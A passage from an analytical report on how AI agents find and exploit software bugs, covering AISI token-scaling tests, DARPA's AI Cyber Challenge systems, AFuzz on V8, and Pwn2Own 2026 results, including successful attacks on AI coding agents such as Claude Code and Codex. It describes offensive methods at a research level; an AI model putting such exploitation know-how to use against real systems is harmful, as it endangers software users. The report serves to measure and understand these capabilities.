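Heelan wanted AI companies to spend billions of tokens attacking targets like Firefox and the Linux kernel through unknown bugs, and to publish the number of exploits even if it was zero. None of these benchmarks quite matches that request. OpenAI came closest when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol on Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox. The model found bugs and put together some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a working exploit by itself. OpenAI has since said that Astra can find and exploit zero-days.

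### Does success level off with more tokens?

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how agents' success on a set of short hacking puzzles changed with their token budget. Success rose steadily as the budget grew. Agents solved about 8% of the puzzles only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some puzzles took up to 50 million. The latest models scored higher still with budgets above 100 million.

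AISI also uses network ranges, simulated computer networks for an agent to attack. One imitates a company's network, and the full attack requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Across seven models released up to February 2026, AISI found gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill for this. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview later finished the whole attack in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

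Even without a plateau, each extra token adds less than the last. Each tenfold increase in the budget brings about the same gain, as with new bugs in Böhme and Falk's fuzzing study.

How much a model gains from a larger budget also depends on its ability, and older models improved less. On a test of medical answers, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This is close to Heelan's second condition.

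These results give little evidence about whether bug discovery levels off. The network ranges measure how far an agent gets in an attack, not how many new bugs it finds. AISI's puzzles also have known solutions, so an agent with a larger budget always has something left to find until it has solved them all. That isn't guaranteed when an agent scans real software.

### One instruction, hundreds of steps

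In both Heelan's work and ExploitGym, a person gave the instructions once and the agent then iterated with feedback, so none of these exploits was one-shot in the sense of a single request to a model. The fastest exploit that Heelan highlights took about 30 minutes and 6 million tokens. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview's successful attempts averaged about 225 calls to the model.

The "search" Heelan describes requires a model that understands the results well enough to choose the next step, as his first condition assumes. This differs from fuzzing, because random changes would not produce a working exploit several hundred lines long. ExploitBench suggests that persistence cannot replace this understanding, since encouraging the weaker models to keep going almost never got them out of the sandbox.

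Repetition still helps a model that can do the reasoning. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs on the bugs it fully exploited without nudges, so a single run would have missed some of them. Heelan's budget and AISI's curves are further evidence of this. These results strongly support the reasoning claim, with search adding to what a capable model can do, but only for exploitation. Exploitation starts from a known bug, whereas an agent looking for new bugs may use 50 million tokens on code that has none.

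## Models and fuzzers combined: the AI Cyber Challenge and agentic fuzzing

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used its AI Cyber Challenge to test how well automated systems could find unknown bugs. Seven finalist teams built systems that had to find bugs in real software, prove each one with an input that triggered it, and repair it. Nobody could help the systems once the final began. The results still don't isolate what the models can do on their own, because the teams had up to two years to build their own expertise into the tools and instructions.

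### The results of the final

The organisers planted 63 bugs in open-source projects written in C or Java. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest by the organisers and members of several teams, reports that most were new bugs based on old ones, so that no model could have memorised them. In two-thirds of the scored challenges, a system received a recent change to the code and had to find the bug it introduced. In the others, the bug could be anywhere in the code. Every scored project came with fuzz harnesses. The final ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models.

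DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43 (68%). (The 54 vulnerabilities in the Jazzer experiment are a different set.) In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The seven systems also found 18 bugs that nobody had planted, 12 of them in Java programs, and produced 11 patches for the 18. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such bugs, 12 of them patched.

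DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, such as a demonstrated bug, a patch or a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. The cost per new bug was much higher, at about $5,000 including patches, because the teams spent $359,000 in total and found 72 different bugs by DARPA's count. Only $82,000 of the total went to models, and the rest went to computing.

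| Team | Score | Planted bugs found | How the system looked for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | Many fuzzers and model agents that share inputs |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | Basic fuzzing, with models for narrow, well-defined tasks |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | Agents that investigate candidate bugs, plus fuzzing |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 23 model-based strategies, plus basic fuzzing |
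| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | A wide range of fuzzing, analysis and model tools |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | Mainly fuzzing, with starting inputs from models |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | Mainly fuzzing, with starting inputs from models |

The bug counts come from *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). The ranking is a poor guide to which team was best at finding bugs, because a patch earned up to six points and a demonstrated bug at most two. 42-b3yond-6ug found nearly as many bugs as the winner but came sixth, mostly because a fault in its own software stopped it from submitting patches properly.

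### What the models added to fuzzing

The success of 42-b3yond-6ug seems to strongly support the search claim, since its system used models for little more than writing starting inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested how much fuzzing could find without a model by running an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the planted bugs, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each vulnerable harness. Over three runs, it found 30 of the 40 C bugs but only 4 of the 23 Java bugs, for a total of 34 out of 63. The organisers had made many of the C bugs easy to fuzz because they intended them as tests of patching.

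The teams found 22 of the 29 bugs that this fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the models, because few teams had added much else to ordinary fuzzing. Some of the 22 needed a file in a strict format, such as a PDF with a form embedded in it. Others lay behind a condition that gives a fuzzer no sign of progress until it is fully met, like the checksum in the picture viewer. Fifteen were in challenges where the system had access to the code changes. Two teams also built fuzzers that steer towards a chosen piece of code, but these found no bugs of this kind that the other teams had missed.

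If the teams found 54 bugs in total, including 22 that the fuzzer missed, they found 32 of the 34 that it could find. Seven systems with model budgets of $50,000 each thus missed two bugs that plain fuzzing finds. Such misses had mundane causes. For example, one bug in systemd causes a crash only on the second run of the same input, so systems that tested each input once threw away valid proofs of the bug.

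Larger failures of this sort caused plateaus unrelated to the supply of bugs. Trail of Bits and Theori scored well early on and then almost stopped scoring, probably because the compiled harnesses for Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, filled about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably did only parallel fuzzing and simple model-written patching would have finished in the top three.

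In one case, the search itself caused a plateau. A harness for PDFBox, a library for reading PDF files, made six planted bugs reachable, all of which make the program hang or run out of memory. Once a fuzzer hit an easy hang, it kept hitting the same one and could not reach some of the deeper bugs. No team's system repaired the easy hang during the search and then continued, although Lebar's model did roughly that between finds in his compiler tests.

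These results don't show exactly how much each component contributed. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the systems with parts removed, and a different fuzzer or a longer run might have found more than 34.

### MLLA: a model that writes input generators

Team Atlanta's system included a component that relied on models for nearly every step, described in Team Atlanta's *MLLA*. The name stands for Multi-Language LLM Agent. In its full mode, it works like this:

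1. An agent reads the fuzz harness and picks out the functions that handle data from outside.
2. Another agent traces which functions those call, and flags dangerous operations such as running a system command. A helper agent looks up the source code of any function the others ask about.
3. A further agent examines each flagged spot, decides whether an attacker could really exploit it, and writes down the conditions that an input must meet.
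4. The last agent writes a Python script that generates inputs meeting those conditions.
5. The system passes the script's output to its fuzzers, which use it as seeds and mutate it further.

It is important that the model writes a script rather than the file itself. For the picture viewer, a model could write one malicious file byte by byte, but it would have to calculate the checksum correctly, and the fuzzer's next random change would make that checksum wrong. A script can choose a new caption length each time and recalculate the checksum to match, so it produces thousands of different files that all pass the check. Every team in the final that had models generate inputs had them write scripts.

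Team Atlanta illustrates this with Apache Tika, a program that extracts text from files. Tika had added support for a type of 3D design file, a ZIP archive containing several XML files. To reach the bug, an input needs a valid archive, a manifest that points to the right file, and XML that makes Tika fetch something from an outside address. A script can produce a correct archive and manifest every time and vary only the XML.

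MLLA also has a quick mode, which reads only the harness and writes varied seeds without tracing the rest of the code. Team Atlanta cannot say exactly how much either mode contributed in the final, because it had turned off detailed logging to save money. The organisers' logs confirm that MLLA helped to find at least seven different vulnerabilities. Its contribution is hard to separate from that of the fuzzers, because they also received MLLA's failed inputs, and a fuzzer that turned one into a crash was credited with it.

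### FuzzingBrain V2 and its suspicious points

Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed *All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain* with a second system, described in *FuzzingBrain V2*. It is organised around what they call a suspicious point, which names a function and a type of bug, and describes the place by what the program is doing there. For the picture viewer, it might read: "after reading the caption length from the header, the function copies that many bytes without comparing the length with the space set aside." A suspicious point covers less than a whole function but more than a single line. A model that has to judge a whole function tends to focus on one part and overlook the rest. A single line doesn't give it enough context to tell a bug from safe code, and models often get line numbers wrong anyway.

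The system divides a program by feature, such as "reading captions", and goes through the functions one at a time. An agent records anything suspicious, even if it is unsure. Another agent then checks each point more thoroughly by tracing the code around it, and rejects the point only if certain that it is harmless. Sheng and colleagues reason that trying and failing to trigger a suspected bug does less harm than missing a real one. For each surviving point, an agent writes and runs scripts that generate inputs. After 15 failures, it can also see which functions the program executed. Meanwhile, a fuzzer mutates the failed inputs, and a second fuzzer explores the whole program in the background from seeds that a model wrote.

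Sheng and colleagues tested this on the 40 planted C bugs from the final and found 36. Team Atlanta had found 29 of them in the contest, but the comparison favors the new system because it used newer models and the researchers specified which fuzz harness and error detector to use for each bug. They had also taken part in the final, so they could study its bugs before designing the system. The comparison with Claude Code is better evidence that the scaffold helps. Claude Code found 26 of the bugs with the same information, the strongest of the same models and up to two hours of human guidance per challenge.

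Two of the 36 are bugs in curl that no team found in the final and the plain fuzzer also missed. To reach one of them, an input has to be correctly encrypted with a key that appears in the source code. The agent needed 108 attempts and made its breakthrough after seeing which functions its earlier attempts had executed. Finding the two bugs cost $111 and $130.

The costs also show how a single run levels off. On systemd, the system found three of the four planted bugs for about $18, then spent another $361 without finding the fourth. On the network program shadowsocks-libev, it found four of five for about $19, then spent another $330 without finding the fifth. More than half of the $1,786 spent on all 40 bugs went to the four that the system never found. It kept flagging new suspicious points in the meantime. On systemd, their number rose from 14 to 487 after it found the third bug.

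Outside the benchmark, Sheng and colleagues report 41 previously unknown bugs in 19 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23 by the time the paper was written. The abstract gives a smaller count of 29 bugs in 12 projects, all fixed. The researchers budgeted about $200 per project, but their table lists only projects where the system found something, so it doesn't show how often a search on that budget finds nothing.

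### AFuzz: from an old bug to a new one

FuzzingBrain V2 reads the code without any particular mistake in mind. *Agentic Fuzzing*, by contrast, describes a system that starts every search from a past bug. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, call the system AFuzz, although it has no fuzzer in the usual sense. Its seeds are old bug reports instead of files, and an agent does the work of mutation:

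1. The agent reads a report, the patch and any demonstration, and works out why the bug happened.
2. It looks for other places where the same cause could produce a bug, and writes a hypothesis for each.
3. It writes test programs to check the hypothesis, runs them, and revises them if nothing happens.
4. It repeats any successful test independently and writes a report for a person to review.

A different agent handles each step. Park and Yun ran the system on Chrome's V8 engine for about a month in early 2026. It found 40 bugs, three of which other people had already reported. Four of the 40 earned a total of $35,000 in bounties, and two received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. Many of the rest are cases where V8 gives a wrong answer or breaks the rules of JavaScript, which may matter little for security. But new bugs in V8 are hard to find. Google fuzzes it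 continuously, and when Park and Yun ran a leading JavaScript fuzzer on it for 72 hours, they found nothing.

The agent found one of the rewarded bugs by starting from the report of an older one. In the older bug, one of V8's compilers stored the number of inputs to an operation in a space too small for numbers above 65,535, so larger numbers lost their leading digits. The agent found the same mistake in another of V8's compilers. Mutating the old JavaScript demonstration would not have exposed the new bug, which is reachable through WebAssembly, a separate language that browsers also run. Searching for similar-looking code would not have found it either, because the two pieces of code look different. Google's own AI system had found the original bug but apparently not the new one.

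AFuzz rescans for old mistakes, which is all m132 says models do, but the cause of an old bug can recur outside the original code. With 100 old V8 bugs as seeds for each engine, AFuzz found five bugs in SpiderMonkey, the engine in Firefox, and 14 in JavaScriptCore, the engine in Safari. One of the 19 was a duplicate. The best result for 100 seeds on V8 itself was nine bugs, perhaps because V8's developers had already looked for repeats of their own mistakes.

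### Diminishing returns from old bugs

Park and Yun collected 3,146 past bugs but could afford to run only about 750. Two problems determined how much they got from that budget, and both are examples of the discovery curve flattening.

The first is repetition. Many reports describe different symptoms of the same cause, so separate investigations arrive at the same hypothesis about the same code. AFuzz therefore keeps a record of every place it has examined and what it suspected there. When an agent proposes a new hypothesis within 20 lines of an old one, a small, cheap model compares the two, and AFuzz drops the new one if it repeats the old one. A fuzzer's coverage record serves a similar purpose.

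AFuzz also has to choose the order in which it uses old bugs. Similar bugs tend to be reported together, because one person or one fuzzer has been working on the same part of V8, so taking the newest reports first means repeating nearly the same investigation. AFuzz instead represents the meaning of each old bug's analysis as a list of numbers, and always picks the bug least like those it has already used. In a test with 100 seeds, 94% of the resulting hypotheses were new, compared with 91% when AFuzz chose bugs at random and 80% when it took the newest first.

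However, fewer repeats did not lead to more bugs. The varied selection found three, the newest-first selection two, and the random selection six. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, as Park and Yun acknowledge. The results also fit the possibility that spreading out the search to postpone a plateau produces hypotheses that are new but not necessarily likely to be correct.

Avoiding repeats has a drawback, because an agent may miss a bug the first time. Park and Yun took 21 bugs that AFuzz and simpler versions of it had found, and ran the full system on the same seeds five more times. In its best setting, it found a given bug in about 30% of runs and 15 of the 21 at least once. A second pass over the 750 old bugs would therefore probably find some bugs that the first pass missed, even with no new ideas about where to look.

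### A fuzzing campaign in a day

Models can also do the groundwork for a conventional fuzzer. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (Trail of Bits, July 2026) describes how the company, which had come second in DARPA's contest, asked an OpenAI model to find a dangerous class of bug in zlib. Many people have reviewed this compression library, which is used in a huge range of software. The work is part of a joint project with OpenAI, so Trail of Bits is not a neutral judge of the model.

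Nobody told the model how to look for bugs. It concluded that rereading such well-studied code would waste tokens, so it set up fuzzing instead. It wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points, built versions of zlib with unusual settings to reach code that the standard version leaves out, and turned existing tests into seeds. Trail of Bits estimates that a skilled researcher would have needed weeks for this work. The most productive harness reproduced what happens when the operating system cannot accept data as fast as zlib writes it, a situation that zlib's existing harness never creates. The company says the model found several bugs, but it is withholding the details until zlib's maintainers have fixed the bugs.

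Lebar made the opposite switch on LLVM, from fuzzers to agents that read the code. In both cases, results from the familiar method had levelled off on that program, and changing the method produced the gain. On zlib, the model switched methods on its own.

Trail of Bits considers disciplined reporting the hardest part. Early on, the model found a real crash that could occur only if a program used zlib in an extremely unlikely way. The model dismissed the crash as unreachable in practice, but an automatic crash check would have counted it as a success. The company warns that without strict rules about what to report, an agent will produce "mountains of noise with high confidence", such as crashes caused by misusing the library or ordinary errors from malformed files. Trail of Bits did not run the model without such rules, but the warning is consistent with the many false positives that other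 teams have reported for logic bugs.

### Removing parts of the loop

All these systems combine search and reasoning in one loop. A model suggests where a bug might be and what input could trigger it, a program runs that input and many variations, and the outcome guides the next suggestion. In an ablation, researchers remove one part and repeat the test to learn what that part contributes. Sheng and colleagues did this with FuzzingBrain V2.

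| Part removed | Bugs found, of 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Background fuzzer | 35 |
| Agent that checks suspicious points | 30 |
| Division of the program by feature | 29 |
| Tools that show what the program executed | 28 |
| Fuzzer that works on suspicious points | 19 |

The background fuzzer had been the first to find 21 of the 36 bugs. Without it, the system lost only one bug but took up to twice as long. Counting the bugs each component found first can therefore badly overstate how much the system needs that component. The seven bugs credited to MLLA may overstate its importance in the same way.

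The last row, which seems to show that targeted fuzzing matters most, doesn't separate mutation from reasoning. The targeted fuzzer mutates failed inputs and also runs the inputs that the model writes, so without it the system cannot test the model's ideas. With only background fuzzing from model-written seeds, the system found 19 bugs quickly but none of the 12 that Sheng and colleagues class as hard.

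Removing the tools that show what the program executed gives a clearer result. The model could still read the code, form a theory and test it, but it could not see where an input had gone wrong. The number of hard bugs found fell from nine to one. As in SWE-Test, feedback helped turn nearly correct attempts into successful ones, and here it helped most with the bugs that required the most reasoning.

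In a test of AFuzz, Park and Yun withheld the old bugs from the agents and asked them only to look for flaws in the same parts of V8. The agents found two bugs in total across three levels of reasoning effort, with about $1,000 for each level, compared with nine when they had the old bugs. They also proposed more hypotheses that repeated earlier ones, so the old bugs had broadened the search as well as supplied ideas.

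Park and Yun also compared AFuzz with a single agent that had the same instructions but did all four steps itself. For about $1,000, this agent could examine 300 old bugs as leads at low reasoning effort, which yielded two bugs, or 82 at high effort, which yielded eight. AFuzz showed no such advantage from higher effort, finding four bugs from 127 leads at low effort and three from 39 at high effort. The numbers are small, but one plausible explanation is that AFuzz's fixed steps already supply some of the planning that a single agent has to work out for itself.

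## Pwn2Own in 2026: entries, wins and duplicate bugs

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the program, the budget and often the bug. At Pwn2Own, contestants choose their own targets and tools, work for as long as they like, and have to break fully updated products. This makes the contest closer to everyday vulnerability research, but we can learn much less from its results about how anyone worked.

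In Berlin in May, contestants earned $1,298,250 for 47 unique zero-days. The Taiwanese company DEVCORE won overall with $505,000, ahead of STARLabs SG with $242,500 and Out Of Bounds with $95,750. In Cork in October, contestants earned $1,262,000 for 98 unique zero-days, as Gibson (2026) reports in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*. Ikotas Labs became the first Japanese team to win overall, and Xint came second.

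| Contest | Unique zero-days | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin 2025 | 28 or 29 | $1,078,750 |
| Berlin 2026 | 47 | $1,298,250 |
| Ireland 2025 | 73 | $1,024,750 |
| Ireland 2026 | 98 | $1,262,000 |

The Ireland 2025 figures come from the organiser's post, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (Childs, 2025). Accounts of Berlin 2025 differ by one bug. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3M Paid* (2026) gives 29, while Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI, gives 28 and attributes the number to the organiser. Depending on which count is used, the number of zero-days rose by slightly less or slightly more than two-thirds in Berlin. It rose by about a third in Ireland. Prize money rose by 20% in Berlin and 23% in Ireland.

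Ireland's total is higher than Berlin's partly because its winners used more bugs per attack. Contestants in Ireland succeeded in 51 of 63 attempts, according to Dotekomanie's *Hackeři prolomili Pixel 10 a odnesli si přes 560 tisíc dolarů* (2026). That averages about 1.9 zero-days per success, compared with about 1.3 for Berlin's 36 successes. Three of the entries in Ireland used 19 zero-days between them. One used seven to break into a Philips lighting hub, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026). The other two used chains of five and seven against an Oracle database.

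Prize money is an even worse measure of the number of bugs. In Berlin, a single bug in VMware's ESXi, which runs virtual machines, earned $200,000, while the fifth winning entry against Windows 11 earned $7,500. DEVCORE's four entries used ten bugs and earned 39% of the prize money. In Ireland, three wins against Google's Pixel 10 phone earned $562,500, or 45% of the total.

### More exploits than stage time

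Before the Berlin contest, the Zero Day Initiative turned away researchers who had working exploits, for the first time in the contest's 19 years. Dustin Childs, who speaks for the initiative, confirmed in Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) that its submissions had risen 450% in a year. That figure also covers bug reports made outside the contest. Berlin received close to 100 entries in the 72 hours before registration closed on 7 May.

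Childs attributed the increase in entries to AI, which researchers had used to find bugs and to write the documents they needed to register. Help with the documents could raise the number of entries without anyone finding more bugs, because a researcher who already had an exploit but would once have been put off by the paperwork can now finish it quickly.

Submissions also include poor reports. Childs said the programme uses AI agents to filter these out, so that an analyst looks at 20 cases instead of 1,000. He may have meant those numbers only as an illustration, but they suggest that a 450% rise in submissions could come with a much smaller rise in real vulnerabilities. But the growth extended beyond Pwn2Own. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Google figures showing that monthly vulnerability disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July.

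Nobody has reliably counted the researchers who missed out. Security Point Break repeats a figure of more than 150 from the website AwesomeAgents.ai, but says it has not verified the figure. According to the same unverified report, a group called xchglabs had prepared 86 vulnerabilities in AI and container software, and the organiser rejected them all. If so, that group alone had nearly twice as many bugs as the whole contest recorded, though some of the 86 may have been minor or already known.

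The shortage of slots also hurt accepted contestants. A researcher known as ggwhyp had prepared an attack on Firefox for Windows that started from a web page and ended with control of the computer. When the organiser rejected the entry, ggwhyp reported the flaws to Mozilla, which fixed them in Firefox 150.0.3 in the week of the contest. Contestants must attack the latest version, and Childs confirmed that the fix eliminated other Firefox entries.

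Some of those contestants had probably found the same bug as ggwhyp, although a fix can also break an exploit that merely depends on nearby code. The published results list two Firefox entries as withdrawn and a third as failed, without giving reasons. If the patch caused these outcomes, some of the entries may have been collisions that the collision count leaves out. Both contestants who withdrew won prizes on other targets, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for the withdrawals.

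### Who used AI, and for what

Trend Micro's summary of the Berlin contest reports that only a few teams worked entirely without AI. In Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), a member of its threat research team reports that every team he spoke to had used a language model.

The two accounts cover different teams and count different things. The researcher attended the sessions where contestants explained their exploits to the organiser, but only for some of the AI products on the target list. People who attack AI products may be more likely than others to use AI themselves. He also counted any use of a language model. Nearly everyone had used one for the required written explanation, and teams that do not speak English found it helpful for translation. The summary describes AI's role in assessing targets, finding bugs and developing exploits, so a team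 that used AI only to translate its explanation could count as an AI user in the researcher's account but not in the summary.

Counting the teams that used AI also hides differences between entries from the same team. DEVCORE used AI to support its attack on Microsoft Exchange but not for its attack on the Edge browser, according to its *Why AI Still Needs the Hacker's Mind* (2026). Neither Trend Micro account gives the number of teams its author spoke to, so they show that AI use was common but not what share of the 47 zero-days it helped find.

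Many of the teams the researcher met had used a coding agent to find their first bugs, and everyone reported a high rate of false positives at that stage. He compares these to the dead ends in ordinary bug hunting, and thinks the tools' speed matters more than their accuracy. That makes sense for a contest, because contestants can test suspected bugs beforehand and bring only a working exploit. The results therefore contain no false positives, and they don't show how many each team discarded.

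Other teams used AI mainly to develop their exploits, especially to hide attacks from security software. Nobody in these sessions reported using Mythos Preview or taking part in an AI company's security programme. For these teams at least, the Berlin results show what people could do with the models generally available in spring 2026.

### Simple tools in the scaffold

After trying coding agents himself, the same researcher came to think that the scaffold may matter more than the model. He was surprised by how basic the agents' tools were. They mostly used `grep`, which searches text for a pattern, and `find`, which locates files, along with short Python scripts and downloads from the internet. He saw no sophisticated use of constraint solvers, which work out what input would satisfy a set of conditions, or of maps showing how a program's parts depend on each other. He thought the agent's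 speed with these simple tools was enough to mimic a skilled analyst.

His observation about the tools gives little support to his view about the scaffold. If the scaffold provides little more than text search, the model has to interpret most of the results itself. He also says he used a lot of tokens, and he did not compare the same model in different scaffolds. Shi and colleagues did, and Kimi-K2.6 solved far more of their tasks in one scaffold than in another. This is stronger evidence that scaffolds matter, and it is consistent with what he saw, because a scaffold can make a large difference without advanced analysis tools.

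He expects contestants to bring their own bug-finding scaffolds to the next Berlin contest, perhaps running models on their own computers so that their discoveries do not leak.

### Duplicates in Berlin

The Zero Day Initiative's daily posts list 49 entries in Berlin. The table counts them by target. A win with a known bug is one in which at least one bug was a collision.

| Target | Wins with new bugs only | Wins with a known bug | Failures | Withdrawals |
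|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI products** | | | | |
| Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI Codex | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cursor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiteLLM | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| LM Studio | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ollama | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chroma | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| NVIDIA Megatron Bridge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
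| **Other products** | | | | |
| Windows 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft Edge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mozilla Firefox | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Apple Safari | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft Exchange | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft SharePoint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| VMware ESXi | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **26** | **10** | **8** | **5** |

Ten of the 36 successful demonstrations used a known bug. Nine of these were among the 23 wins against AI products, and one was among the 13 wins against everything else.

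DEVCORE's lead researcher, Orange Tsai, says that when hackers everywhere use AI to look for bugs, different teams can easily find the same ones. He says DEVCORE avoids this by choosing unusual types of bug and difficult targets. The discovery curve also predicts overlap between the bugs found by people who run similar models on the same code.

But contestants could have found the same bugs in the AI products even if everyone had worked by hand. Trend Micro traces the weaknesses in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to the same few causes, such as powerful developer tools that the agents rely on and misplaced trust between agents and users, so anyone who studied these products would probably look there first. Windows 11 also counts against Tsai's explanation, because five entries broke it without using any known bugs. However, Windows is far larger than a coding agent, and it is not clear from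 the results whether those five contestants used AI.

A collision can also be with a bug the vendor already knows about or with another contestant's bug. Security Point Break took the collisions on Claude products as a sign that Anthropic was finding bugs before outsiders did and that several teams were arriving at the same flaws. The posts support this. Anthropic already knew about Viettel Cyber Security's bug in Claude Code, while Compass Security's matched an earlier attempt. Trend Micro says that two of the four entries repeated bugs from earlier in the contest.

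The published labels do not always reliably show whether a duplicate bug was found by another contestant or already known to the vendor. The Zero Day Initiative reported that Out Of Bounds' attack on Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, shared a bug with "a previous attempt". Yet the posts list no other attempt on Ollama in Berlin, and Trend Micro describes the bug as known but not yet patched. The difference matters because two contestants finding the same bug independently gives some evidence of how many bugs are left to find, whereas a vendor may have learned of a bug in many ways.

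Failures and withdrawals are even harder to interpret. Trend Micro says there were more withdrawals than expected but declines to guess why. Frequent updates are one possible reason, since a contestant might spend weeks on an exploit for a program like Ollama and then find that it does not work on the latest version.

### Duplicates in Ireland

In Ireland, the overlap was clearest on Samsung's Galaxy S26. All seven attacks on the phone succeeded, but six included at least one known bug. On the first day, three teams each used a chain of four bugs. Cybernews' *Hackers crack Samsung Galaxy S26 with single email in zero-day attack* (2026) reports that only five of the 12 bugs were apparently new. Two of the next day's three attacks also combined new and known bugs, while the third used only one bug, according to GSMinfo's *Galaxy S26 зламали сім разів на Pwn2Own* (2026). The seventh attack,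 on the last day, used one new bug and one known one.

Origo's *Rájárt a rúd a Samsung Galaxy S26-ra* (2026) reports that Viettel received $31,250 for an attack with one new bug, while Ikotas Labs received $11,000 for an attack with three. Viettel went first and Ikotas third, so the random draw for the order probably affected their payments more than Ikotas's two extra new bugs did.

Contestants also won three of four remote attempts on the Pixel 10. Ikotas earned the full $300,000, Xint earned $150,000 with a chain that included a collision, and a joint team from Mobile Hacking Lab and CENSUS Labs earned $112,500 for two bugs, according to KultureGeek's *Pwn2Own*. The fourth team could not get its exploit working in time. One contestant withdrew a separate attack through the phone's USB port.

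Contestants also hacked other products repeatedly. TecnoAndroid's *Samsung Galaxy S26 violato altre tre volte al Pwn2Own Ireland* (2026) lists five successful attacks in one day on Home Assistant Green, a hub for controlling household devices. It does not specify which attacks used known bugs, so a table like the one for Berlin would have too many gaps to be useful.

Much less information is available about AI use at the Ireland contest. In the public statements quoted by Cybernews, Ikotas describes an attack that needs only a single email, but doesn't say how the team found the bugs or whether a model helped. In the announcement as Gibson reports it, the organiser says that the exploits will help to train its own research capability, but gives no figures for the contestants' use of AI. The higher total in Ireland is therefore not evidence that AI use had grown since May.

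Collisions also happened before this wave of AI tools. In 2025, Childs recorded one at the Ireland contest, where one of the four bugs an entrant used on a Philips lighting hub matched an earlier entry. To show that AI has made duplicates more common, someone would need to compare collision rates on similar targets over several years.

### Why the totals cannot measure a plateau

In Berlin, contestants demonstrated 24 new zero-days on the first day, 15 on the second and 8 on the third. The number of scheduled entries also fell, from 22 to 18 to 9, so each day produced roughly one zero-day per entry. A running total of the zero-days therefore looks like a flattening discovery curve even though the yield per entry changed little. In Ireland, the daily count rose from 32 on the first day to 45 on the second, leaving 21 for the third.

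Ireland in 2025 comes closer to showing diminishing returns. The first day's 17 attempts produced 34 unique bugs, while the 17 attempts scheduled for the last day added only 17. Later entrants were more likely to repeat a bug that somebody had already shown, and the last day also had a withdrawal and a failure. But the draw decides who goes later, and contestants attack different products on different days, so the drop is weak evidence of how many bugs remained.

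Stage time also limits annual totals. If a contest has room for 50 entries and each brings one new bug, its total will be 50 whether researchers worldwide found 60 bugs that year or 6,000. Berlin was full, so we can't tell from its 47 zero-days how much the supply of bugs grew. Ireland accepted more entries but required most contestants to have earned past bounties, which changed who could take part.

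The targets also change from year to year. Berlin had one AI category in 2025 and four in 2026, when AI products accounted for 27 of the 49 entries. According to TrendAI (2026), one of those categories existed because NVIDIA had become a sponsor and brought its own products. In Ireland, the organiser added a category for health devices and no longer had a separate one for storage devices from QNAP and Synology, which contestants had broken into in 2025. A new and poorly tested target can raise the total even if researchers are finding fewer bugs in everything else.

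The prizes discourage contestants from showing everything they have, because one working chain wins and a second way into the same product adds little. Trend Micro reports that the teams attacking Megatron Bridge, a tool for converting AI models between formats, had found many exploits although each team needed only one. The head of Ikotas wrote before the Irish contest that he had several ways to take over each of the two phones and would report them all to the manufacturers. Estimating a plateau would require counting these extra bugs, which the contest total excludes.

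The total also leaves out the effort behind it. It doesn't include a team that searched a browser for three months, found nothing and never registered, though long searches that find nothing are what one would expect at a plateau. Nobody entered an attack on the iPhone 17 in Ireland, although the top prize was about €260,000, according to TecnoAndroid. Researchers may have tried and failed, expected to fail, or had a more profitable use for what they found.

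A failed attempt at Pwn2Own does not necessarily mean that the target is secure. In Berlin, the only contestant to attack Oracle's Autonomous AI Database could not get the exploit to work. Less than five months later in Ireland, two teams broke into the same product, one with a chain of five zero-days and the other with a chain of seven.

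## What the person did and what the model did: two Pwn2Own winners

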